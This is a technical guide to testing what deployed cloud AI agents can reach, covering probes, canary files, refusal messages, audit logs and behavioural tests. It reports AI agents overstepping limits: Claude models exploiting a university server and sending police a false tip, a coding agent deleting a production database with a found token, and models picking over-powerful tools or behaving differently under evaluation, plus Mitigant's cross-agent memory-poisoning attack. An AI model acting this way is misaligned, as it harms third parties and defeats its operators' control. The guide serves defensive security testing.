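Before removing anything on Google Cloud, the company can use the Policy Simulator to replay the last 90 days of calls under the proposed policy. According to Google Cloud's *Policy Simulator for allow policies*, the simulation fails if the whole project or organisation has more than 5,000 log entries, which a busy agent could easily exceed. The tool also can't evaluate grants with conditions, such as an end date, or permissions on AI Platform models. Because it replays the same 90 days, it wouldn't flag the removal of access to the audit archive. The agent's owner should approve each removal,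 because the owner is more likely than any of these tools to identify access tied to the tax year.

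## How do you test whether a deployed agent can reach other cloud resources?

A company can test an agent's reach by running a probe, a small program that makes harmless requests from where the agent runs, using the agent's own identity. Testers compare each result with the expected result they wrote down beforehand. These live requests show how the platform actually responds, including the effect of any policy left out of a prediction based on a permissions graph.

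### Agreeing the limits

Before the probe sends any requests, the owners of the invoice agent and of every resource in the test should agree in writing on which accounts, identities, hours and types of request the test covers, and on who can stop it. The head of payroll especially needs to know, because a failed test will look like someone breaking into the salary files.

Tests must also follow the cloud provider's rules. AWS's *Vulnerability Reporting* lets customers test their own AWS infrastructure without prior approval, but only for services on a published list. AWS doesn't support customer security tests of Connect Customer, for example, because of the risk of damage. A company should therefore check the list for every service in its test, including AgentCore. An answer on AWS re:Post, Amazon's question-and-answer site, quotes another rule that bars customers from assessing the AWS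 services themselves or AWS infrastructure outside their own account.

Google requires no notice of a test that affects only the customer's own projects, according to its *Cloud Security FAQ*. Microsoft requires no notice for Azure either, but an outside tester needs written authorisation from the resource's owner. Microsoft also reserves the right to interrupt an attack in progress, even if it is part of a valid test. The remaining requests could then fail, and the testers might mistake those failures for good isolation.

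An older version of Microsoft's *Penetration Testing Rules of Engagement* prohibits testers from accessing data that isn't wholly their own and from going beyond a proof of concept. Stopping at a proof of concept is sensible on any platform. Once the probe has read one harmless file in the payroll bucket, the testers know that the agent has access, and they have no reason to open a salary file.

### Writing down the expected answers

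The expected answers should come from the agent's purpose as recorded in the registry rather than from its current policy. If the testers copied them from the policy, any mistaken grant would also appear in the expected answers, and the test would pass.

A separate column for the results expected from the policy is still useful. On Google Cloud, Policy Troubleshooter works out whether one principal can use one permission on one resource. According to Google Cloud's *Troubleshoot IAM permissions*, it considers grants as well as denials and principal access boundaries, both of which Policy Analyzer misses.

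The company can correct a policy that doesn't match the agent's purpose without waiting for a live test. If the live result differs from what was predicted from the policy, the prediction left something out, such as a grant in the payroll bucket's own policy, and predictions for other agents may be wrong for the same reason.

Writing the answers first also makes it harder to explain away a bad result. A tester who finds that the invoice agent can download the payroll agent's image might otherwise dismiss it because agents have to download images.

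### Placing canary resources

A canary resource is a harmless marked file, image or store that the company places to test whether an identity can reach it. For the payroll bucket, it could be a text file containing a random phrase. If the probe returns the phrase, it must have read the file, and the test has not exposed anyone's salary.

The testers should put the canary in the same folder as the salary files and encrypt it with the same key, since access can depend on both. A canary in a new bucket would reveal a wildcard grant that covers every bucket, but not a grant that names the payroll bucket.

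Testing access to agents' memories and runtimes takes more care, because a note planted in the payroll agent's memory could influence its later sessions, and a test request to the agent might start real work. The company can instead test against a stand-in agent deployed in the same account, with its own memory store, image repository and code interpreter. The stand-in returns a fixed phrase when another program calls it, and its identities have no access to anything valuable.

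Testing with a stand-in reveals permissions that cover the whole account, like those in Amazon's starter toolkit. A reviewer still has to check the policies for permissions that name the payroll agent's memory store, because the test can't detect them.

After the test, the canaries can stay in place as an alarm. Nobody has a legitimate reason to open them, so the company should investigate any access outside a scheduled test. This works only if the platform logs access to them.

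### Making the requests as the agent

The probe needs to use the agent's real identity in its real runtime. A developer who tries to open the payroll bucket from her laptop tests her own permissions and network connection. The invoice agent has a different role, and policy conditions and network rules may apply differently to its runtime.

The probe should be ordinary code that sends a fixed list of requests. If testers instead asked the agent to open a salary file, the model might decline, and the test wouldn't show whether the storage service would have allowed the request. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also warn that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation.

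Deploying the probe as a separate agent often won't work. On Google Cloud, a separate deployment would get its own identity, without the invoice agent's grants. On AWS, if the role's trust policy names the invoice agent's runtime, no other runtime can use the role. The company can avoid both problems by including the probe in the invoice agent's deployment, as a routine that only the company's release system can start. The release system should supply the list of targets during the test, because a list left in the image would help anyone who copied the image.

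The probe first queries the platform for the identity it is running under. If that identity on Google Cloud is the shared service agent instead of the one the company chose, the testers have found a serious problem before requesting any files.

The agencies recommend testing agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment, before deploying them. A sandbox is a good place to check that the probe is harmless, but its policies and resources differ from those in production. The company therefore has to repeat the test in production to learn what the deployed agent can reach.

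### The test table for the invoice agent

The table assumes the invoice agent runs on AWS with the narrow policy described earlier, which lets it read one bucket, add rows to one table and call one model. A model registry catalogues the versions of a company's models.

| Target | Harmless check | Expected result | What a surprise would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice bucket | Read a canary invoice | Success | The probe, token or network may be faulty, so the refusals below prove nothing |
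| Another account or project | Read a canary file in the sales department's account | Refusal | Someone has granted access across accounts or, on Google Cloud, at the folder or organisation level |
| Payroll bucket | Read the canary beside the salary files | Refusal | The agent's role or the bucket's own policy is too broad |
| Image registry | Download the stand-in's image, which contains only a marker | Refusal | The agent may be able to copy other agents' code and settings |
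| Other agents' memories | Read a marked record, using the correct identifier | Refusal | Only hidden identifiers may be protecting other agents' conversations |
| Code interpreters | Have the stand-in's interpreter return a fixed phrase | Refusal | The agent can run code under another identity |
| Other agents | Send the stand-in a test request | Refusal | The agent may be able to use more powerful agents as confused deputies |
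| Its own model endpoint | Request a one-word reply | Success | The probe is faulty or the agent lacks a permission it needs |
| Other model endpoints | Request a one-word reply from a model it doesn't use | Refusal | A hijacker could use a costlier model or one with weaker safeguards |
| Model files and registry | Read a marker stored with a customised model and a test entry in the registry | Refusal | The agent may be able to copy a model that contains private information |
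| Provider-run systems | None; review the identity's documented permissions | Only what the agent needs to run | The company should change the identity or ask the provider to explain |

The testers should check read and write access separately, because an identity that can't read a memory store may still be able to add to it. They can try to add a marked record to the stand-in's memory, upload a marked image to its repository and overwrite a canary model file. They should test permission to delete only on a canary.

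One permission, writing to the table of payments due, is too risky to test in production. The payment program pays everything in that table, so a test row could send real money. The company can instead confirm this permission from the record of the agent's ordinary work.

### Why refusals need controls

If the platform refuses every request it should, the company may have isolated the agent well, or the probe's token may have expired. The probe can rule out an expired token by reading the canary invoice before and after the other requests. The later read would also show if the provider interrupted the test partway through.

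The target needs a control too. A payroll administrator should open the payroll canary using the exact name the probe used. If she can't, the file may be missing or the name may be wrong, so the agent's failure to open it doesn't show that its access is blocked.

If an agent unexpectedly reaches a resource, repeating the request with a second, ordinary identity that has no grants helps explain why. Unit 42 ran this check on Google's restricted images and found that ordinary customer-managed identities couldn't open them. It concluded that only the service agent had access, which goes slightly too far, because identities it didn't test might have had access too.

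The combinations for the payroll canary look like this:

| Invoice agent | Identity with no grants | Payroll administrator | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | Refused | Succeeds | The agent has no access by this route |
| Succeeds | Refused | Succeeds | The agent's identity has been given access |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | The file is open to many identities, perhaps to everyone |
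| Refused | Refused | Refused | Inconclusive, because the file may be missing or misnamed |

If only the agent's identity has access (the second result), the company should find and remove the grant. If everyone has access (the third), narrowing the agent's role would not help, and the company has to correct the bucket's policy. Trying to access the file from an account outside the organisation would show whether it is open to the public or only to staff.

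### What a refusal means

A test can easily pass falsely if it requests a file that doesn't exist. In Amazon's S3 storage service, the error for a missing file depends on whether the caller may list the bucket's contents. AWS re:Post's *Why Does S3 Return 403 Instead of 404* demonstrates this with a bucket containing a single picture. A caller without permission to list the bucket got "access denied" when requesting a second picture, while a caller with that permission got an error saying the picture didn't exist.

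A misspelt file name can therefore look like a successful denial. A "not found" error from the payroll bucket would be a bad result, because it would mean the invoice agent can list the names of the salary files.

Google Cloud's permission errors are more ambiguous. According to the company, an error can mean that the caller lacks a grant, that a denial or boundary blocks the request, or that the resource doesn't exist. The standard refusal message includes the words "or it may not exist". Testers can use Policy Troubleshooter to look for the policy responsible, and use the administrator's control test to show that the resource exists.

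AWS usually gives more detail. Its messages generally distinguish an explicit denial from a missing grant and name the type of policy responsible, as *Troubleshoot access denied error messages* explains. In early 2026, AWS began rolling out messages that also identify the exact policy if the caller is in the same account or organisation, as described in *Enhanced access denied error messages with policy ARNs*. The testers can then confirm that the payroll denial came from the rule they wrote for it.

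Even in a detailed message, AWS names only one type of policy when several would refuse a request. Suppose the message for the payroll canary names the permissions boundary. The invoice agent's role could still contain an unnecessary grant on that bucket, which would start working as soon as someone loosened the boundary, so the role needs checking even though the test passed. For storage requests, AWS gives detailed messages only if the bucket's owner and the caller belong to the same organisation.

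Network controls can also hide an excessive permission. Google's VPC Service Controls put a perimeter around chosen projects and block access to their services from outside. Google Cloud's *Retrieve VPC Service Controls errors from audit logs* lists the distinctive wording of the resulting errors, which also include a unique ID for finding the matching log entry. If a perimeter stops the invoice agent from reading the payroll canary, the testers should also check whether the agent's identity has permission to read it. They can do this with Policy Troubleshooter, without opening the perimeter.

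Keeping a resource's name secret protects it the least. Unit 42's researchers could not access Google's restricted bucket even after its name leaked, but on AgentCore they needed only a leaked identifier to access another agent's memory. The probe should therefore always have the correct identifier. If it can then read the stand-in's memory, the agent fails the check, even if the identifier would have been hard to guess.

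| Why the request failed | How to recognise it | How long the protection lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit denial | The error or a policy tool identifies the denial | Until someone changes that rule |
| No grant | The error or a policy tool finds no permission | Until someone adds a grant that covers the resource |
| Network block | The error or log identifies a network control | While requests have to cross that control and it has no exception for them |
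| Missing resource | The administrator can't open it either | It was never protected |
| Wrong or unknown name | The request succeeds with the correct name | Until the name leaks |

An explicit denial is the best result for the payroll bucket because a careless grant elsewhere won't override it. Writing one for every resource the invoice agent doesn't need would be impractical, so most of the refusals in the table will come from missing grants. These refusals also protect the resources, but any later policy change could add the missing grant, so the test is worth repeating.

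### What the logs should show

After the probe finishes, the testers should look for each request in the provider's logs. If the invoice agent read the payroll canary and the logs have no record of it, the agent has access it shouldn't have, and the company can't tell when someone uses that access.

Default settings make the second problem likely. Google Cloud leaves data access logs off by default for every service except BigQuery, according to its *Best practices for Cloud Audit Logs*. AWS calls the equivalent records data events. Customers must turn them on for Gateway, which connects agents to tools, and pay extra for them, according to AWS's *Enable CloudTrail data event logging for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway resources*. A busy gateway could produce thousands of entries in a short time.

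The company should turn on these logs before the test and leave them on afterwards for its most sensitive resources. Turning them off would save money but make a real intruder harder to detect.

CloudTrail, AWS's record of calls, may also omit a refusal if a policy on a private network endpoint blocked the request and the endpoint and the caller belong to different accounts. The probe should therefore keep its own record of each request, its result and its time.

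### Mitigant's exercise on AgentCore

Mitigant published a more aggressive test in June 2026, based on the permissions Unit 42 found in Amazon's starter toolkit. Its software creates two temporary agents in one AWS account, an attacker and a victim, and gives the attacker the toolkit's wildcard role. It then tries four routes in sequence and deletes both agents. The test takes about four minutes, mostly to set up the agents, and the attack takes less than one.

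The attacker got the identifier of the victim's memory store from the victim's image, as Unit 42's researchers had. A single request then returned the victim's conversation history, which included production credentials, revenue figures and identity checks. These were presumably sample records, because the exercise creates its own victim. The attacker then added a false instruction to the memory, and AgentCore's normal consolidation process turned it into a lasting record that could affect the victim's later sessions.

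The other two routes went through code interpreters and the victim's runtime. Mitigant presents all four as validated but gives the most detailed results for memory.

By default, CloudTrail recorded management calls, such as listing the account's agents, but not the calls that read the memory, changed it, started an interpreter session or invoked the victim. After Mitigant turned on data events, those calls appeared among many routine ones. The logs still did not show their contents, so an investigator could prove that one agent had written to another's memory but could not see what it had written.

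After a real attack, removing the attacker's permission would stop further changes to the victim's memory, but the false instruction would remain, and the log wouldn't identify it. The company would have to inspect the memory store. After its own tests of write access, the company should delete the marked records and confirm that AgentCore hasn't turned them into lasting memories.

Mitigant's exercise tests whether organisation-wide rules would stop an agent with the wildcard role, and whether the security team would notice it. Unlike the test table, it doesn't check the invoice agent's own permissions. It gives the wildcard role to a separate agent, so it can succeed even if the company has scoped the invoice agent perfectly. Each run also produces draft detection rules to help the security team. Mitigant sells the platform that runs the exercise, but a company could build something similar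 with its own temporary agents.

Either version belongs in a separate test account. Mitigant designed its exercise to leave existing agents alone, but while the wildcard role exists, it covers every AgentCore agent in the account. The test account should have the same logging and organisation-wide rules as production, or you won't learn much about production from the results.

### Fixing a failure and repeating the test

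Suppose the first run goes as expected except that the invoice agent can download the stand-in's image. The likely cause is the wildcard in AWS's sample role, which covers every repository in the region. The company replaces it with the name of the invoice agent's own repository and runs the whole table again, including the requests that should succeed, because a mistyped repository name could stop the agent from starting.

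The right fix for that error is to correct the name. Putting the wildcard back would also make the agent work, but it would restore the access the test exposed.

Mitigant also recommends keeping memory identifiers out of images and supplying them when the agent starts. This is worth doing, but the identifier could still leak some other way, so the company also has to restrict the memory permission.

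Testers should allow time for changes to take effect. On Google Cloud, changes to a service perimeter can take up to 30 minutes, so a test run after five minutes might fail even though the company has already fixed the problem. A test can also wrongly pass if someone has just opened the perimeter and the old block still applies.

### Running the checks at each deployment

The company can automate the checks in the table by storing each one with its target, action, expected result and, where the platform provides it, the policy that should cause the refusal. Unit 42 recommends controlled security testing before an agent goes into production. To do this, the release system can install the new version in the real runtime, run the probe, and send invoices to the agent only if it passes.

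A failed check should stop the release, but the old version of the invoice agent may use the same role. If it does, it already has the excess access and is still reading suppliers' files, so the company has to fix the role promptly, even if nobody needs the new version yet.

Testing only the agent that has changed would also miss some failures. In the earlier example, 20 agents each had a memory store and an image repository. A full test of whether any agent can reach another's resources would need

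20 × 19 × 2 = 760

checks. At one second each, they would take under 13 minutes. Adding another agent raises the total to 21 × 20 × 2 = 840. Of the 80 new checks, 40 ask whether the new agent can reach the existing agents' resources, and 40 ask whether the existing agents can reach the new one's. A test of the new agent alone would skip the second 40, although an old wildcard would give the existing agents access immediately.

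Using a stand-in reduces the number of checks. Testing all 20 agents against the stand-in's memory store and image repository takes only 40 checks, and would reveal any account-wide wildcard for those resources. The company could run these 40 checks every night and at each deployment, and run the full set only for larger changes.

Each check should have three possible results: pass, fail and inconclusive. An inconclusive result, such as a timeout or a missing canary, shouldn't count as a pass. But if one check in 1,000 is inconclusive by chance, the probability of at least one in a full run is

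1 − 0.999^760 ≈ 53%

so more than half of all full runs would stop for no good reason. Repeating each inconclusive check once would reduce this to about 0.08%, if the causes are independent. A service outage would affect many checks together, and the release should then wait. The system should never repeat an unexpected success in the hope of getting a refusal, because even one successful read proves that the agent had access.

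Permissions can change without a deployment, such as when an administrator adds the invoice agent to a policy weeks before its next release. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend logging changes to identities and privileges and auditing them regularly for drift. The company can use those log entries to trigger the relevant checks immediately and keep the nightly run as a fallback.

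Automatic tests should also set off the canary alarms, and the security team should confirm that they do. If the team silences alerts from the invoice agent's identity to avoid nightly interruptions, it will also silence the alert that a hijacked invoice agent would cause. It is better to match each alert to a scheduled request by time and target, and to investigate any alert without a match.

### What a customer can't test

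None of these checks shows what the agent's identity can reach inside the provider's own systems. Unit 42's researchers tried to open restricted Google images as the default service agent and succeeded. AWS prohibits customers from running a similar test on its infrastructure outside their own accounts, and Google allows only tests that affect no one else's projects. If a deployment log contains the name of a provider's private bucket, the customer should report it to the provider and not try to open the bucket.

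Customers therefore depend partly on the provider's own testing. AWS is responsible for protecting the infrastructure that runs its services, and outside auditors regularly test its security. Customers are responsible for how they configure AgentCore. An audit can give general confidence in the provider, but it may not cover whether a particular agent service's identity can read a particular repository.

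A company should ask its cloud provider which provider-owned resources the agent's identity can read or change, what prevents it from reaching other customers' deployments, and whether anyone has tested those limits since the last major change to the service. On Google Cloud, the company can also replace the default service agent with an identity whose permissions it controls. The probe can then confirm at every deployment that the agent is running under that identity.

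## Do agents use access they do not need, and can a test rule it out?

Agents sometimes use access they don't need, even with no attacker involved, and a behavioural test can't rule this out. A probe of the invoice agent's identity shows which actions the platform would allow, but not which of them the model will choose. Parkinson and colleagues similarly point out that enforcement limits what an agent may do, but within those limits the agent can still pick a more powerful tool than the task requires.

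Suppose the invoice agent has two tools that can enter an invoice. One adds a single row to the table of payments due, and the other is an administrator's tool that can rewrite the whole table. If the company leaves the second tool available, it is relying on the model never to choose it.

### An experiment on tool choice

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) measured how often models make this kind of choice in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*. They built 544 simulated scenarios in eight fields, including databases, healthcare and government. Each scenario had a user's request and six tools, three ordinary and three more powerful than the task needed. Any of the six could complete the task alone. Two AI models and then human reviewers checked this, because choosing a stronger tool would be reasonable if the ordinary ones couldn't do the job.

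The first call to each ordinary tool returned a temporary error, such as a service being briefly unavailable, but a second call to the same tool would have worked. The stronger tools always worked the first time. The agent had five turns, and the researchers counted a violation if it used a stronger tool before trying every ordinary tool.

Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. Rates ranged from 2.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. These results required no malicious instructions.

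The rates do not estimate what happens in real deployments, because every ordinary tool failed on its first call, which would be unusual in a working system. The agents' standard instructions also didn't tell them to avoid the stronger tools, so the experiment measures unnecessary use of those tools more than disobedience.

### What changed the rate

Tool failures made the largest difference. Parkinson and colleagues reran the scenarios on eight models in October 2026. Qwen3-8B used a stronger tool in 8.1% of scenarios when every tool worked immediately. With the temporary errors, it used one too early in 56.6%. In the original experiment, 48 of GPT-5.2's 53 violations came after at least one ordinary tool had failed, and the other five were on its first call.

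Training models to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably reduce violations. Yang and colleagues applied one such method to two small models. It cut their harmfulness scores by more than four-fifths, but the violation rate fell only from 68.8% to 62.5% in one model and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in the other. Training models directly to choose less powerful tools worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's violation rate from 64.9% to 27.0%.

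Parkinson and colleagues also tried instructing agents to follow least privilege and retry at the same level first, and labeling each tool with its power and cost. The table adds a stricter measure that counts any use of a stronger tool. No scenario required a stronger tool, because a second call to an ordinary one would have worked.

| What the agent received | Qwen3.5-397B, too early | Qwen3.5-397B, at any point | GPT-5.2, too early | GPT-5.2, at any point |
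|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.4% | 77.2% | 5.7% | 16.0% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 2.4% | 9.7% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 0.0% | 2.4% |

One scenario, in which Qwen3.5-397B had to publish an article, shows the gap between the two measures. Without the labels or the instruction, the model tried one ordinary tool, got an error and switched to a stronger one. With the labels alone, it tried all three ordinary tools once before using the same stronger tool, so the switch no longer counted as too early. With both the labels and the instruction, it retried the first tool successfully.

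A low rate can also mean that an agent gives up easily. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed only 19.9% of the scenarios with nothing extra, usually because it tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. For an agent that can make payments, stopping is a good response to a fault, but someone then has to finish the work.

### Anthropic's report on unintended actions

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic described cases in which its Claude models had acted beyond their tasks on real websites. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact as minimal and the cases as much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents Anthropic had reported in July and September. Most of the cases involved what the company calls persistence, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal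 Tests*. When a model couldn't finish a task as given, it worked around the restriction instead of stopping.

| What the model did | Access it had | Would tighter limits have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| Used a flaw in a university's server to run commands there, after a public analysis tool failed | Live internet access | Yes, if the test had used an offline copy |
| Sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide | A web tool that could submit forms | Yes, if the tool could not submit forms |
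| Took tokens that a local government's property map gives to browsers, and used them to query the map's server | Live internet access | Only by blocking the map too, since the map probably needs that server |
| Used link-shortening services to get around a length limit on web addresses | A tool for fetching web pages | Yes, if the tool had blocked those services |

The models in these cases had more internet access and broader tools than they needed. Narrowing a cloud identity's permissions would not have helped, because the models were using websites that belonged to other organisations. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* reports that Anthropic has since stopped some of the evaluations, moved others offline and heavily restricted what models can do with its web-fetching tool.

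Instructions were weak protection. In the police case, the instructions barred the model from logging in or sharing personal information but didn't mention submitting forms. In another evaluation, the model was instructed to stop before the final submission, but it submitted several times because it expected another confirmation page.

### Two incidents with broad cloud credentials

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where developers try out changes, when it ran into a credential that didn't match. According to the founder's account in Financial Express' *‘AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing’*, the agent then found a token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume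 at Railway, the company's cloud provider. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains.

The token gave access to everything in the customer's Railway account. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that narrower tokens existed, including ones limited to a single project or environment. A token limited to staging should have prevented the deletion. But PocketOS needed the token for domains, perhaps including those of its production services. The narrower tokens don't restrict which operations a program can perform within a project or environment, so a production token might still have allowed the agent to delete the database. A token that could change only domains would have been safer, as would keeping the token out of files the agent could read.

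Railway recovered the data and extended its dashboard's 48-hour deletion delay to deletions requested by programs. The delay would have limited the harm even with the token's broad access.

PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* reports the founder's view that both these rules and Cursor's own safeguards failed. When he asked the agent to explain its action, it listed the rules it had broken. The list is poor evidence of why the agent acted, because a model can write a plausible explanation whatever the actual cause.

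The second incident, at Amazon in December 2025, is disputed. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* relays a Financial Times report that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, caused the disruption by pushing code to production. The Stack attributes this account to four Amazon employees. Amazon blames a misconfigured role and denies that AI was the cause. It says the disruption affected one cost-reporting service in one region and could have happened with any developer tool.

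Under both accounts, an agent could have taken a harmful action through a role that was too broad. Amazon's spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected". A role that couldn't change production would probably have prevented the disruption, whether the engineer or the agent chose the action. Amazon has since required a second person to review production access.

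### Teleport's poll

These cases show that agents can misuse excess access without an attacker, but they don't show how often this misuse leads to an incident. Teleport, a company that sells access controls, polled more than 200 US infrastructure security leaders for a 2026 report. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates*, 76% of organisations with over-privileged AI had incidents, compared with 17% of those with least-privilege controls. Teleport says excess access predicted incidents better than any other factor it found.

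A gap of 59 percentage points is too large to be due to chance in a sample of this size, but it doesn't prove that the extra access caused the incidents.

Organisations with more agents have more opportunities for something to go wrong, and they may also find it harder to keep permissions narrow. Suppose each agent has a 3% chance of an incident in a year, regardless of its permissions. A company with 47 agents would have a 76% chance of at least one incident (1 − 0.97^47), and a company with six would have a 17% chance (1 − 0.97^6). These would match Teleport's figures even though permissions had no effect. The reported figures don't rule this out. Generally weak security could also lead to both broad permissions and more incidents.

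A company may also discover excess permissions only because it investigated an incident, and so report both, while a company that has never had an incident may assume that its controls are good.

Teleport's definitions are also broad. Its "AI in infrastructure" includes compliance automation and communication between machines, as well as agents, and its incidents probably include suspected ones. In the whole sample, 35% confirmed an incident and another 24% suspected one. About 70% said their AI had more access than a person in the same role would get. If that group had an incident rate of 76% and everyone else had a rate of 17%, the overall rate would be about 58%, close to the 59% who either confirmed or suspected an incident.

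A better study would track similar companies before and after they narrowed permissions, and count only incidents in which an agent used access it didn't need. The poll fits the view that narrower access helps, but a stronger reason to hold that view is that an agent can't delete a database if the platform denies its identity permission to do so. Teleport's chief executive goes further and says the AI itself isn't what is unsafe. The tool-choice experiment contradicts this, because models with identical access had violation rates from 2.6% to 64.9%.

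### How to run a behavioural test

A company can measure its own agent's choices by giving it access it doesn't need and watching whether the agent uses it. Unlike a probe, which the platform should refuse, this test works only if the platform allows the unnecessary action, so it belongs in a separate test account with no real data.

For the invoice agent, the test could work as follows:

1. The testers deploy a copy with the same model, prompt and tools as the production agent.
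2. They give its identity access to canary resources, such as a mock payroll bucket and an administrator's tool for a mock payments table.
3. They assign ordinary invoices and block some of the tasks. In some runs the usual tool fails once and would work on a second try. In others the platform permanently refuses access to an invoice, and the agent should stop and report the problem.
4. They count every use of a canary from the provider's logs, then reset the account before the next run.

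The canaries should offer a way around the block. For example, a copy of the refused invoice in the mock payroll bucket gives the agent a reason to look there. With only irrelevant files in the bucket, the agent would have much less reason to look, so a clean result would be weaker evidence that it avoids access it doesn't need. The task shouldn't mention the canaries or warn the agent about them unless the production prompt has the same warning.

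Testers also need to record whether the agent finished the work, because an agent that does nothing would get a perfect score if they counted only violations. In Parkinson and colleagues' rerun, labels reduced Llama-3.1-8B's use of stronger tools from 12.9% to 3.9%, but the share of tasks it completed fell from 82.0% to 45.2%, partly because it kept calling tools that didn't exist.

### What 100 clean runs prove

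Suppose the invoice agent completes 100 independent runs without touching a canary. If its true rate of violations per run is p, the chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 100 runs, p is 2.95%, so an agent that misused its access in about 3% of runs would still pass the test about one time in 20. For n runs, p is about 3/n. The table applies this limit to an agent that handles 200 invoices a day, assuming that the tests resemble its real work.

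| Clean runs | Highest rate still compatible | Violations this rate would produce |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | About 6 a day |
| 300 | 0.99% | About 2 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | About 1 every 5 days |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | About 1 every 50 days |

The true rate may be much lower than these limits, or even zero, but the test can't establish that. For example, GPT-5.2 had no violations in 544 scenarios with both labels and the instruction, and Parkinson and colleagues give an interval of 0% to 1% for that result. By the stricter measure, the same runs included 13 uses of a stronger tool, so the result also depended on what counted as a violation.

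Tests are especially likely to miss rare violations. An agent that misuses its access once in 10,000 tasks has a 99% chance of passing a 100-run test. At that rate, it would commit about five violations while processing 50,000 invoices over 250 working days. Even this low rate could be unacceptable if a single violation deleted a database.

The calculation also requires independent runs. If the testers run ten tasks ten times each, and the agent does the same thing on every repeat, they have only ten independent results, and the limit rises from 3% to 26%. Mixing easy and blocked tasks causes a similar problem. If only 20 of the 100 runs include a block, a clean result can rule out only violation rates above 14% on blocked tasks, where violations are most likely.

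### Why a clean result may not last

A test result applies to one combination of model, prompt and tools. The instruction to follow least privilege cut Qwen3-30B's rate of early violations from 63.4% to 21.3%, so removing a similar instruction from a production prompt could bring back many of the violations it prevented. Even an irrelevant change can affect the rate. DeepSeek-v3.2's rose from 18.6% to 30.7% when Parkinson and colleagues added a note about response times to each tool's description.

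Test results can differ even when the model's name stays the same. Llama-3.1-8B had a violation rate of 55.9% in the original experiment and 12.9% in the rerun. Parkinson and colleagues note that the two studies differed in how they ran the models and ordered the tools. A company should therefore repeat its test after any change to the model, prompt, tools or the service that runs the model, and shouldn't combine the new runs with the old ones.

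A test also shows only how an agent behaves in the situations it includes. Anthropic has reported substantial progress on its original tests of whether models blackmail people, but its follow-up work describes other failures, such as altering records and hiding a code change.

More runs don't help if the agent recognises the test and behaves differently because of it, a possibility the Five Eyes agencies also raise. Suppose it never touches a canary when the invoices look artificial, but uses excess access in 2% of real tasks where it meets an obstacle. It would pass every artificial run, whether there were 100 or 30,000. Realistic invoices and ordinary-looking resource names make recognition less likely, but the testers can't be sure they have prevented it.

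Production logs provide evidence from real work, including any refused attempts to open canaries left in place as alarms, but searching them for rare events can be a large job. After its earlier incidents, Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had a model review the 9.2 million flagged in the first stage. It still didn't discover July's false police tip until September 28.

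Zhou and Zhang recommend evaluating both what an agent does and which unauthorised effects remain possible. Passing a behavioural test therefore doesn't justify leaving the invoice agent with access to the payroll bucket. The test is most useful for permissions the agent needs and the company therefore can't remove, such as adding rows to payments due.
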